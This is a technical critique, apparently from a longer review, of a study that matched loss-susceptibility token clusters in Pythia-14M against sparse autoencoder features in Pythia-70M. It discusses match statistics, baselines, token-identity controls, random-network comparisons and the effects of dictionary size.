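It is not entirely clear which SAEs Gordon and colleagues used. They describe them as the trained SAEs of Lan and colleagues, who worked with two sets, each with 32,768 features per layer. The main set came from EleutherAI, the organisation behind the Pythia models. Lan and colleagues say this set was trained on the residual stream, but the model card for EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-70m-32k*, which has the same number of features per layer, describes SAEs trained on MLP outputs, using 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile. Lan and colleagues trained the second set themselves on the residual stream, using only 100 million tokens from a different dataset.

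The match rate could depend on which SAEs Gordon and colleagues used. Lan and colleagues thought their own SAEs probably captured features less well than the ready-made ones. When they paired features between models, only 2% to 4% of the pairs from their own SAEs passed their filters, compared with 20% to 30% for the ready-made ones. If Gordon and colleagues used the weaker set, a better one might match more clusters. However, using that set could also raise the match rate. Lan and colleagues' own SAEs keep only the 32 strongest features on each token, but the formula that Gordon and colleagues give for the features has no such step, so it would count features as active that the SAE itself sets to zero.

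Even a well-documented SAE is only one of many possible results of training. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Among SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Retraining the SAE might leave the overall match rate stable, but it could well change which clusters match.

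A more serious problem is that the comparison used two models. The aim was to show that two methods find the same structure in the same network. A match between a cluster in Pythia-14M and a feature in Pythia-70M shows only that a pattern in the data left some trace in both. Both models were trained on the Pile, so we would expect both to respond to *United States* however we measured the response. A failed match is also ambiguous, because the larger model might represent the pattern differently or the two methods might disagree even within one model.

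Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch may affect the match rate. They defend the comparison by citing their finding that the Pythia-14M clusters still hold together when the links between tokens come from a larger model's susceptibilities. This finding is relevant, but it compares only the susceptibilities of two models, so it doesn't show whether the activations of Pythia-70M group the same tokens.

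They had already clustered the same tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-70M, so they could have avoided the mismatch by matching those clusters with the Pythia-70M features. This would have kept the comparison within one model without any new SAEs. The result might have been lower, because clustering worked less well in the larger models, but it would have been easier to interpret.

Lan and colleagues' own results give some idea of how far features carry over between models. They compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M by pairing each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own. They measured how well the two sets of feature directions lined up after the best linear transformation, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For calendar features in the middle layers, the score was 0.65, compared with 0.07 when they shuffled the pairs. Nearly all comparisons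 outside the first layer were statistically significant.

Those scores apply to a selected minority of features, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which the features responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or line breaks, because including them greatly reduced the similarity. Susceptibility clusters contain a lot of punctuation and spacing, so the evidence that features carry over between models is weakest for some of the most common kinds of cluster. Neither of the two models was Pythia-14M.

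### Before and after the token

A difference in token position also complicates the comparison. The susceptibility of *March* reflects the model's prediction at *in*, but Gordon and colleagues describe measuring the feature's strength at *March* itself.

| | At *in* | At *March* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has read | *She will leave in* | *She will leave in March* |
| What it predicts | The next token, here *March* | Whatever follows *March* |
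| What the comparison uses | The loss on *March*, for the susceptibility | The SAE features, for the match |

This is an inference from their definitions, and they do not discuss it. If it is right, the comparison is between how a network predicts a token and how it represents that token afterwards. The two could be closely related, but that is not guaranteed.

The later position also makes some matches easy. The residual stream at *March* starts from a vector that represents that token, so a feature can recognise the token with almost no computation. If every token in a cluster is the same, such a feature will be active on the whole cluster, even if it doesn't depend on the context. This may partly explain why fixed phrases matched so often. For example, a feature for *States* would match the cluster for *States* after *United* without representing *United*.

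Measuring the features one position earlier would test whether the network has a feature for the context in which it predicts the token. For the cluster of *True* and *False*, the earlier position is the line break before the answer. The model has not yet read either word there, so a feature that was active at that position, and rarely elsewhere, would have to reflect the question. A match there would be much better evidence that the cluster and the feature involve the same computation. If most matches disappeared at the earlier position, the original result would mainly concern how the model represents tokens it has just read.

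The earlier position is also limited, because its activations carry a mode's context pattern but not its continuation. If the same text can be followed by either a line break or a capitalised word, the activations before the continuation are identical in both cases, so no feature at that position can distinguish them. Susceptibilities differ between the two cases because they depend on which token came next. The most informative design would use both positions with the same clusters and thresholds. The difference between the two match rates would then show how far the 50.8% depends on the model having already read the token.

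### Later work

The ICML 2026 version of the paper still has the 50% figure in its abstract, where Gordon and colleagues write that the matches validate that both methods recover similar structure. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or public review of the comparison, no released code, and no newer study that compares susceptibilities with SAE features.

The closest later work compares the shape of the loss with a circuit instead of autoencoder features. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets in nested sequences such as ([]()). They identified the responsible components by changing their outputs and observing the effect on the predictions. At all 154 saved checkpoints, they also measured how sharply the predictions change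 when the weights of each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs move. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in this sharpness tended to accompany changes in the component's effect on the predictions, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after controls. Much of this relationship came from a trend shared by the whole model, although some of their other measures distinguished individual components.

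Ji and colleagues' interventions give independent evidence of what each component does, which a comparison with SAE features does not. But they studied components on a single task and did not group tokens, so their result cannot confirm or refute the 259 matches.

Ji and colleagues also raise a concern about sampling. In Pythia-1B, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the settings were tight enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the term that holds the weights in place, not the loss. Their concern was about estimates of the local learning coefficient, but susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling, and nobody has reported whether the samples for Pythia-14M preserve its predictions. Gordon and colleagues also obtained clusters from Gaussian noise. Comparing those clusters with the same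 SAE features would show whether the agreement depends on the loss.

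## Which statistic should count as a match, and against what baseline?

A feature that captures the same pattern as a cluster should fire on most of the cluster's tokens and on little else. Gordon and colleagues defined a match by activation frequency, which estimates only the feature's recall, the share of the cluster's tokens on which it fires. A feature can have high recall simply because it fires often on all kinds of tokens.

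Suppose a sample of 100,000 tokens in context contains a cluster of 200. Feature F fires on 4,000 tokens, 190 of them in the cluster. Feature G fires on 150 tokens, 120 of them in the cluster. If the cluster consists of opening brackets before multiple-choice options, F might respond to opening brackets in general, and G mainly to those before options. G is the better candidate for the same pattern, but a recall threshold of 0.8 accepts F, with recall 0.95, and rejects G, with recall 0.6.

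### Seven ways to score a match

Let $C$ be the set of tokens in the cluster and $A$ the set on which the feature fires. Four common statistics depend only on the sizes of these sets and their overlap:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\quad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\quad J=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|},\quad F_1=\frac{2|A\cap C|}{|A|+|C|}.$$

$J$ is the Jaccard overlap. It always ranks features in the same order as $F_1$, because $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$.

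The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the feature is stronger on a random token from the cluster than on a random token from outside it, with ties counting as half. Mutual information measures how much it helps, when guessing whether a token is in the cluster, to know whether the feature fired:

$$I=\sum_{a,c} p(a,c)\,\log\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the feature fires and $c$ is 1 if the token is in the cluster. Dividing by the entropy of cluster membership turns this into a share between 0 and 1. Activation correlation is the ordinary correlation between the feature's strength and $c$. The table treats both features as simply on or off.

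| Statistic | F | G | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.60 | High for any feature that fires often enough |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.80 | Perfect for a feature that fires once, inside the cluster |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.05 | 0.52 | Low for a broad feature that covers the whole cluster |
| F1 | 0.09 | 0.69 | Same as Jaccard |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.80 | Barely affected by false alarms if the cluster is rare |
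| Mutual information (share) | 0.40 | 0.50 | Ignores the direction of the association |
| Activation correlation | 0.21 | 0.69 | A few very strong activations can dominate it |

F scores higher than G on AUC, as it does on recall, even though it fires on 3,810 tokens outside the cluster. That is 19 times the size of the cluster, but only 3.8% of the outside tokens. G scores slightly higher on mutual information, but a feature that fired on every token except those in the cluster would get a perfect score on that measure.

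Jaccard overlap ranks the two features sensibly, but a low value can mean that a feature is either too broad or too narrow. F is too broad and scores about 0.05, but a feature that fired on only ten tokens, all in the cluster, would be too narrow and get about the same score. Recall and precision are therefore still worth reporting alongside any combined score.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 statistics of this kind on vision and language models. They took the best label for each neuron, deleted half of the labelled examples at random and checked whether the score fell. In a second test, they doubled the labelled examples by adding random ones. Recall fell for only 46% of neurons in the deletion test, and precision never fell in the doubling test. (The paper swaps the names "recall" and "precision".) AUC, with the label as the target, fell for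 53% in the deletion test. F1, Jaccard overlap and correlation fell for at least 93% of neurons in both tests.

The difference can be smaller in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues scored how well each statistic separated correct from incorrect labels for neurons with a known function. On a scale where 1 is perfect, recall scored 0.80, Jaccard overlap 0.81, and correlation 0.88, the best result. Recall therefore has some use, but it is weakest when a feature is much broader than the group it supposedly matches, which is the case that matters here.

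Precision also depends on how common the cluster is in the sample. Suppose an analyst tests F on 30 tokens from the cluster and 600 from elsewhere, roughly the numbers in the published comparison. F would fire on about 28 of the 30 and 23 of the 600, for an apparent precision of 0.55 instead of 0.05. If F fired on other clusters as often as on other text, it would also pass the published baseline check, since 3.8% is below 5%.

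The average cluster has 976 of the 780,000 tokens. A feature that fired on 80% of such a cluster and 5% of everything else would have a precision of about 2%. Running the SAE on all 780,000 tokens would reveal this low precision. It would take little compute compared with computing the susceptibilities, which took Gordon and colleagues up to five days on 16 GPUs for the smallest model.

### Features that miss good examples

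G's recall of 0.60 could mean that G represents something slightly different from the cluster, or that it detects the same pattern unreliably. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, and those texts cannot show where it fails to fire.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such failures are. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts on which the feature fired and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested scored very well for interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

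Poorly written test texts do not seem to be the main reason features failed to activate. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. However, Tian and colleagues discarded about four-fifths of the features they sampled, because the features were too rare or stopped firing when the text around the token was shortened, so the sensitivity of those features is unknown.

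Gordon and colleagues measured recall on whole clusters instead of relying on top examples, which is a strength of their design. But with a fixed cutoff of 0.8, a feature that responds to the right pattern but misses many instances counts as no match. Low precision can also be misleading. If the clustering leaves out some members of a pattern, or splits them between two clusters, a feature that fires on all of them will appear to have false positives.

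### One cluster per token, many features

Gordon and colleagues describe each token as belonging to one cluster, whereas an SAE represents a token with many features. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted about 30 active features per token in SAEs for GPT-2 Small.

They also found features that work in combination. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on *of* after many expressions of quantity, and others fire with it in *one of*, *some of* and *all of*. In *many of*, the *some of* and *all of* features both fire, but the *some of* feature fires more strongly. If susceptibilities produced a cluster of *of* after *many*, no single feature would match it, even though the SAE represents the distinction. Gordon and colleagues give this general reason for not overinterpreting their match rate.

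Best-match scoring, the simplest way to compare clusters with features, pairs each cluster with its highest-scoring feature. Several clusters can share a feature, so one broad or odd feature can produce many matches. In one case, a single feature matched five unrelated clusters.

One-to-one assignment prevents this. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each cluster and each feature at most once. Suppose the Jaccard overlaps are:

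| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cluster B | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Best-match scoring gives feature 1 to both clusters. Taking the best pair first gives feature 1 to A and leaves B with a score of 0.10, for a total of 0.70. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with feature 2 and B with feature 1, for a total of 1.05.

*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) used this algorithm with Jaccard distances to pair features from two SAEs. Requiring one-to-one pairs doesn't always change the result much. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs from different training runs, letting features share a partner raised average similarity only slightly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter rule and counts a feature as shared only if separate assignments based on encoder and decoder weights agree and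 both similarities pass a threshold. Clusters have no encoder or decoder, but an analyst could make two assignments from separate halves of the text and keep only the pairs that appear in both.

One-to-one assignment is too strict if the clustering has split a single pattern into several clusters. For example, four clusters of *and* share a feature, and one-to-one assignment could match at most one of them to it. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use optimal transport to allow fractional matches. They give each feature a mass according to how active it is, then find a way to move all the mass from one SAE's features to the other's with a low total penalty, where moving mass between dissimilar features adds a larger penalty. A feature can send 60% of its mass to one partner and 40% to another.

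For clusters, the mass could be the number of tokens. Nobody seems to have tried this, and an analyst would still have to decide how to handle the thousands of features that have no related cluster. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that two features can fire on the same tokens, at the same relative strengths, and write in completely different directions, which no score based on tokens alone can detect.

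Statistics for comparing whole groupings are less suitable. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) sorts the older ones into three families, which count pairs, find best matches or measure shared information. The Omega index is a pair-counting method for groups that overlap. Two items agree if they share exactly the same number of groups in both groupings. *Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) gives the formula

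$$\omega=\frac{\omega_u-\omega_e}{1-\omega_e},$$

where $\omega_u$ is the share of pairs that agree and $\omega_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two tokens from the same cluster share one cluster, so they agree only if they also share exactly one active feature. With about 30 active features per token, two similar tokens will often share more than that, and the index counts this extra similarity as disagreement.

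Measures based on mutual information can be extended to overlapping groups, but the result depends on how the analyst scales it. McDaid, Greene and Hurley (2011), in *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms*, showed that a popular scaling gave unintuitive results and proposed another. DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge (2026), in *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers*, count five possible scalings. They prefer to find each group's best Jaccard overlap with a group in the other clustering, then take an average weighted by group size. They normally do this in both directions and add a term for items that belong to no group.

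It only makes sense to score the match from clusters to features. There are 510 clusters and 98,304 features, so at most about 0.5% of the features could have a cluster of their own, and averaging both directions would give a low score however good the matches were. DeWolfe and colleagues suggest a one-way score for cases where complete coverage is not the aim. Weighting clusters by size would make a cluster of 7,071 prepositions count about 100 times as much as a cluster of 71 underscores, so an unweighted average would be a useful second figure.

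Sparse probes allow several features to match one cluster together. The usual method ranks features by the difference between their average activation inside and outside the cluster, keeps the top $k$, and trains a linear classifier to predict membership from them. If the classifier performs poorly with one feature but well with five, the SAE contains the pattern but spreads it over several features. Precision and recall on new text are better measures than accuracy, because a classifier that always predicts "not in the cluster" would be right 99.8% of the time in the example above.

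Good probe results also need a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some weights stayed at their random starting values. They predicted properties such as sentiment and programming language from the best single feature. At one sparsity level, accuracy was 0.70 for both ordinary SAEs and those with random feature directions, and 0.65 for those with a random encoder. Guessing would give 0.50. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is likely to contain one that helps predict almost any grouping, even if training has barely shaped its features.

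### Chance, noise and selection

The published matches are not lucky draws. Under the 90th-percentile rule, a feature can pass at about 10% of positions, or fewer if it is rarely active. If an unrelated feature passed on each sampled token with probability 0.1, its chance of passing on at least 24 of 30 would be

$$\sum_{k=24}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{30-k}\approx 3\times10^{-19}.$$

Comparing 98,304 features with 510 clusters gives about 50 million pairs to test, but the expected number of matches by chance across them is only about $2\times10^{-11}$.

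However, this calculation assumes that the feature is unrelated to the tokens in the cluster. A feature that recognises the token *States* would match the *United States* cluster again on any new sample. Shared token identity is therefore the serious rival explanation, and no correction for chance can remove it.

Random variation still affects which clusters pass. A feature that is active on exactly 80% of a cluster has only a 61% chance of passing the 24-out-of-30 test. Testing several features against the same cluster makes a false pass more likely. If five features were each active on 70% of a cluster, each would have a 16% chance of passing, and there would be a 58% chance that at least one passed if their results were independent.

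Larger samples mostly solve this problem. With 200 tokens and the same 80% cutoff, a feature with a true frequency of 70% would pass about once in 1,100 attempts. Reporting intervals would also help, because a simple count of matches doesn't show that a result of 24 out of 30 is compatible with true frequencies from about 63% to 90%.

The samples for choosing a feature and for scoring it should come from different documents, because tokens from the same document are often near-copies of each other. For the same reason, Suvorikova and colleagues calculate uncertainty by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens. Splitting by document may not be enough for the computer-generated maths problems, because different documents use the same templates. Holding out whole types of problem would be safer.

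If separate texts are used for choosing and scoring features, each cluster needs a final test on only one feature, so there are 510 tests instead of 50 million. A simple correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.0001 for each cluster. This stricter threshold hardly matters against the weak baseline of unrelated tokens, but it could matter a lot against a strong baseline, where the differences are likely to be smaller.

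*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a more elaborate correction called knockoffs. Each feature gets an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link to the label. A feature counts only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy does, and the cutoff limits the expected share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, looking for a link to the sentiment of film reviews. With a target of 10% false discoveries, 129 features passed.

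The guarantee depends on modelling the features' distribution correctly. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian model, which is questionable for features that are mostly zero. Knockoffs also test only whether a feature is associated with the label. A feature for *States* is associated with a cluster of *States* tokens, so it would rightly pass, but we still wouldn't know why it matched.

### Controls for token identity

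Gordon and colleagues used the weakest baseline, a set of random clusters. It rules out features that fire almost everywhere but barely tests whether a feature distinguishes a cluster from other uses of the same token.

A stronger baseline would replace each cluster with a group of the same size, built without susceptibilities from random occurrences of the same tokens in the same proportions, and run the whole matching procedure on these groups. A stricter version would also keep the preceding token the same, so that *States* after *United* could be replaced only by another *States* after *United*. If the random groups matched features about half the time, the published match rate would be no evidence that susceptibilities had found anything beyond words and phrases.

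There is reason to expect a fairly high rate from such groups. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports from informal observation that many SAE features fire on only one token or a few. Many susceptibility clusters also consist mainly of one token. Gordon and colleagues mention an earlier project that clustered tokens by their loss gradients, in which most clusters involved predicting the same token.

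It is also possible to test each match individually, by comparing the feature's activity on the cluster with its activity on the same tokens elsewhere. Let $r_{\text{in}}(y)$ be the share of occurrences of token $y$ inside the cluster on which the feature fires, and let $r_{\text{out}}(y)$ be the same share outside. Weighting by each token's share of the cluster, $p_C(y)$, gives

$$\Delta=\sum_y p_C(y)\left[r_{\text{in}}(y)-r_{\text{out}}(y)\right].$$

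Slashes would make a good test, because the 510 clusters include separate ones for slashes in fractions, dates, and file paths or web addresses. Suppose the date cluster has 300 slashes and the sample has 2,000 others. One feature fires on 285 of the date slashes and 1,800 of the others, so $\Delta$ is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Another fires on 240 of the date slashes and 40 of the others, so $\Delta$ is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. Both features meet a recall threshold of 0.8, but only the second distinguishes date slashes from the others.

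A shuffling test would extend this to the overall match rate. The analyst would keep every token where it is, randomly swap cluster labels between occurrences of the same token, and search all the features for matches again. Repeating this many times would show how many matches token identity produces by itself. Because each repetition includes the full search, the test also corrects for the number of features. The feature strengths stay the same, so the language model doesn't have to be run again.

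Token controls have limits. Some clusters may contain almost every occurrence of a token, which leaves almost nothing outside the cluster for comparison. Others leave out tokens that arguably belong, because about a third of the sample is in no cluster. A feature that fires on those tokens would get a lower $\Delta$ even if it captured the pattern better than the cluster does.

If a cluster for a fixed phrase contains only *States* after *United*, shuffling labels within that phrase changes nothing of interest. A match on such a cluster can show that both methods detect the phrase, but not that they agree on anything else. Clusters that mix several tokens or divide one token by use are therefore much more informative. In the published lists, clusters of different tokens with a shared role rarely had a match.

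### Raw activations and random networks

A cluster could pass every token control because it groups tokens by context in a way that any reasonable method would reproduce. To test this, an analyst could cluster the same 780,000 tokens by their raw activations with the same algorithm and match those clusters to the SAE features. Gordon and colleagues note that earlier researchers found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, an older language model, so the approach is feasible.

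The SAE learned from activations, so activation clusters would probably match its features more often than susceptibility clusters do. Their match rate would be a baseline for the susceptibility clusters' 50.8%. If it were 55%, the susceptibility clusters would be matching about as often as we could expect from this procedure. If it were 95%, the two methods would differ much more than the phrase "similar structure" suggests.

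Standard clustering statistics could also compare activation clusters directly with susceptibility clusters, without the complications of matching features. Both would put each token in at most one group, unless the algorithm allows overlaps. The analyst could then check whether SAE features match mainly the susceptibility clusters that also appear in the activations.

The most demanding control replaces the trained network with a random one. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe the features, then measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features fired. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

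Even a random network converts each token into a vector, and in most of the versions tested that vector is the same every time the token appears, so an SAE can learn to detect it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on fewer distinct tokens than features from trained networks and, unlike them, did not become more varied in later layers.

Features of this kind could match many clusters of single tokens. An analyst could test this by training an SAE on a Pythia-70M with random weights and matching its features to the existing 510 clusters. The clusters would still come from a trained model, so the result would show how many matches depend on training the SAE on one too.

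Some evidence suggests that features from the trained network would match susceptibility clusters more often than features from a random one. Interpretability scores differed more clearly between trained and random networks in small models such as Pythia-70M, which the published comparison used, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. But all these results concern how easily people or language models can describe features. Nobody has measured how often features from a random network match the clusters.

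*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should routinely compare their results with those from random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Correcting for multiple tests removes that kind of error, but some interpretability results are well above chance yet no larger than those from a random network. The paper also recommends partly trained networks as controls. These would suit this comparison because Pythia's saved checkpoints would let an analyst see whether matches for fixed phrases appear earlier in training than matches for more abstract patterns.

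## How does dictionary size change the answer?

Gordon and colleagues used a single dictionary size, and another size could have given a different match rate for the same network. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature that fires on 90% of a cluster, and a larger dictionary trained on the same activations replaces it with four features that never fire together and cover 30%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the cluster. The four features together still cover 90%, but the best one has a recall of only 0.3. If a match requires a recall of at least 0.8, the cluster has a match in the small dictionary but not in the large one.

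### Why larger dictionaries have narrower features

A larger dictionary can replace one feature with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode ASCII text.

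The sparsity penalty favours splitting whenever there is room for it. Suppose the activation at the name of a month is $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is a direction common to all months, $r_i$ is a direction specific to month $i$, and the two are at right angles and have length one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an SAE could rebuild this vector in several ways:

| Features used | Number active | Sum of strengths | Squared error |
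|---|---|---|---|
| One for all months | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One for all months and one for the specific part | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One for this month alone | 1 | 1.12 | 0 |

The last option is as accurate as the one above it and has a smaller penalty, because a single direction along $v + \alpha r_i$ needs a strength of only $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ instead of $1+\alpha$. But it uses twelve dictionary entries, one for each month. In a small dictionary, those entries are more useful for something else.

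Splitting can also be partial. Suppose only *March* is common enough to get its own feature. That feature already supplies the shared direction $v$, so if the general months feature also fired on *March*, it would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. Training therefore makes the general feature skip *March*, an effect called feature absorption. The feature's encoder can do this by giving a negative weight to the direction specific to *March*. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Chanin and colleagues identified absorption in features for first letters, where a feature for words that start with S failed to fire on particular S words. The problem got worse in larger dictionaries.

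Absorption stops a general feature from firing on some of the tokens it would otherwise cover, which can be enough to lose a match. For example, if *March* makes up 15% of a cluster's tokens and *May* 10%, a months feature that fires on 95% of the other tokens but skips those two has a recall of about 0.71. Adding the *March* feature would raise recall to about 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues also derived when a broad feature is cheaper than several narrow ones. (They call this outcome absorption too, although here the broad feature replaces the narrow ones.) In their model, $k$ members of a family are present in the same activation, and each active feature costs a fixed amount $\lambda$. Narrow features rebuild the activation exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single broad feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The broad feature is therefore at least as cheap when

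$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.33 for four. With only one member present, narrow features are favored at any $\lambda$. Token clusters are probably close to this case, since a position in a text can hold *March* or *April* but not both. The formula doesn't include the number of features the dictionary can hold, so dictionary size may be the main thing that keeps families like the months from splitting.

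Real SAEs follow this theory only roughly. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, the switch came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. They had planned to score the single winning feature on each input, but that score depended mostly on family size, because a family with $K$ members had a baseline of $1/K$. They measured whole families instead. Matching a cluster to its best single feature also gives a score that depends on family size.

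### How the match rate can fall or rise

A simple model shows what splitting alone does to the scores. Take a family of tokens that the clustering divides into $c$ equal clusters and the dictionary into $m$ equal features, with the smaller groups always nested inside the larger ones. For each cluster, the best feature has

$$\text{recall} = \min\left(1, \frac{c}{m}\right), \qquad \text{precision} = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{c}\right), \qquad J = \min\left(\frac{c}{m}, \frac{m}{c}\right),$$

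where $J$ is the Jaccard overlap. With four clusters:

| Features for the family | Recall | Precision | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Recall doesn't penalise broad features, so splitting them further can only remove matches under a cutoff like the published one. Jaccard overlap rises with splitting until the features are as narrow as the clusters, then falls. Both scores depend only on the ratio of $c$ to $m$, so a high score may mean only that the experimenters happened to choose similar levels of detail for both methods.

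A larger dictionary can also gain matches, partly because it has features for things the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. The SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase *make sure*, but the closest features in the 768-feature SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. A cluster of *sure* tokens that follow *make* could therefore match a feature in the 1,536-feature SAE but none in the 768-feature one.

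More features also give more chances of a misleading match. If each feature independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the test on a given cluster for some trivial reason, the probability that at least one does so is about 1% with 1,024 features, 28% with 32,768 and 73% with 131,072.

Leask and colleagues' figures also roughly indicate where splitting should begin to matter. Most of their SAEs had nearly the same number of active features per token, so the average feature fired on fewer tokens as the dictionary grew. The last column applies their firing rates to 780,000 tokens, the sample size Gordon and colleagues used.

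| Dictionary size | Features active per token | Average firing rate | Tokens per feature in 780,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 35,750 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% | 10,766 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 2,787 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 0.17% | 1,362 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.09% | 673 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.04% | 348 |

The average susceptibility cluster has 976 tokens. By this estimate, the average feature starts to fire on fewer tokens than that when the dictionary has somewhere between 24,576 and 49,152 features, and the published comparison used 32,768. An average feature in the largest dictionary could cover at most 36% of an average cluster, even if it fired nowhere else. The estimate is rough because some features fire far more often than others and GPT-2 differs from Pythia. Still, a modest change to the dictionary size used in the published comparison might noticeably affect the match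 rate.

### Is there a correct size?

Leask and colleagues looked for a fixed set of features that SAEs settle on once they are large enough, and did not find one. If there were such a set, the answer would be to use a dictionary large enough to contain it. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a technique they call stitching, and checked whether the smaller SAE reconstructed activations more accurately. If it did, the added feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice, so they replaced the existing counterparts with the new feature.

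Larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Some of the others resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, which ordinary splitting doesn't explain. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, a small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination. A blue square then needs one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations even if colour and shape are unrelated in the data.

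To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and approximated each of the 49,152 directions using about four of them. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large dictionary's features were not just combinations of them.

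Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. This is sensible for many purposes but awkward here, because choosing the size at which the clusters match best would bias the test toward agreement.

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, had 42% of their features in common. On Llama 3 8B, runs had only 30% in common. When they varied only the dictionary size, larger dictionaries had a smaller percentage in common. They also trained nine SAEs from different random starts, and about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

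Some of these unshared features were interpretable. One fired on *U.S.* in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in another run was unrelated. Gordon and colleagues found two clusters of abbreviations such as *U.S.*, and whether clusters like these match a feature could depend on the random initialization.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues counted two features as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, while Paulo and Belrose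 also required the encoders to agree.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable and unstable features responded to different things. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. If this also holds for Pythia, matches for fixed phrases, which made up a large part of the published successes, should mostly survive retraining, while matches that depend on word fragments would be less likely to.

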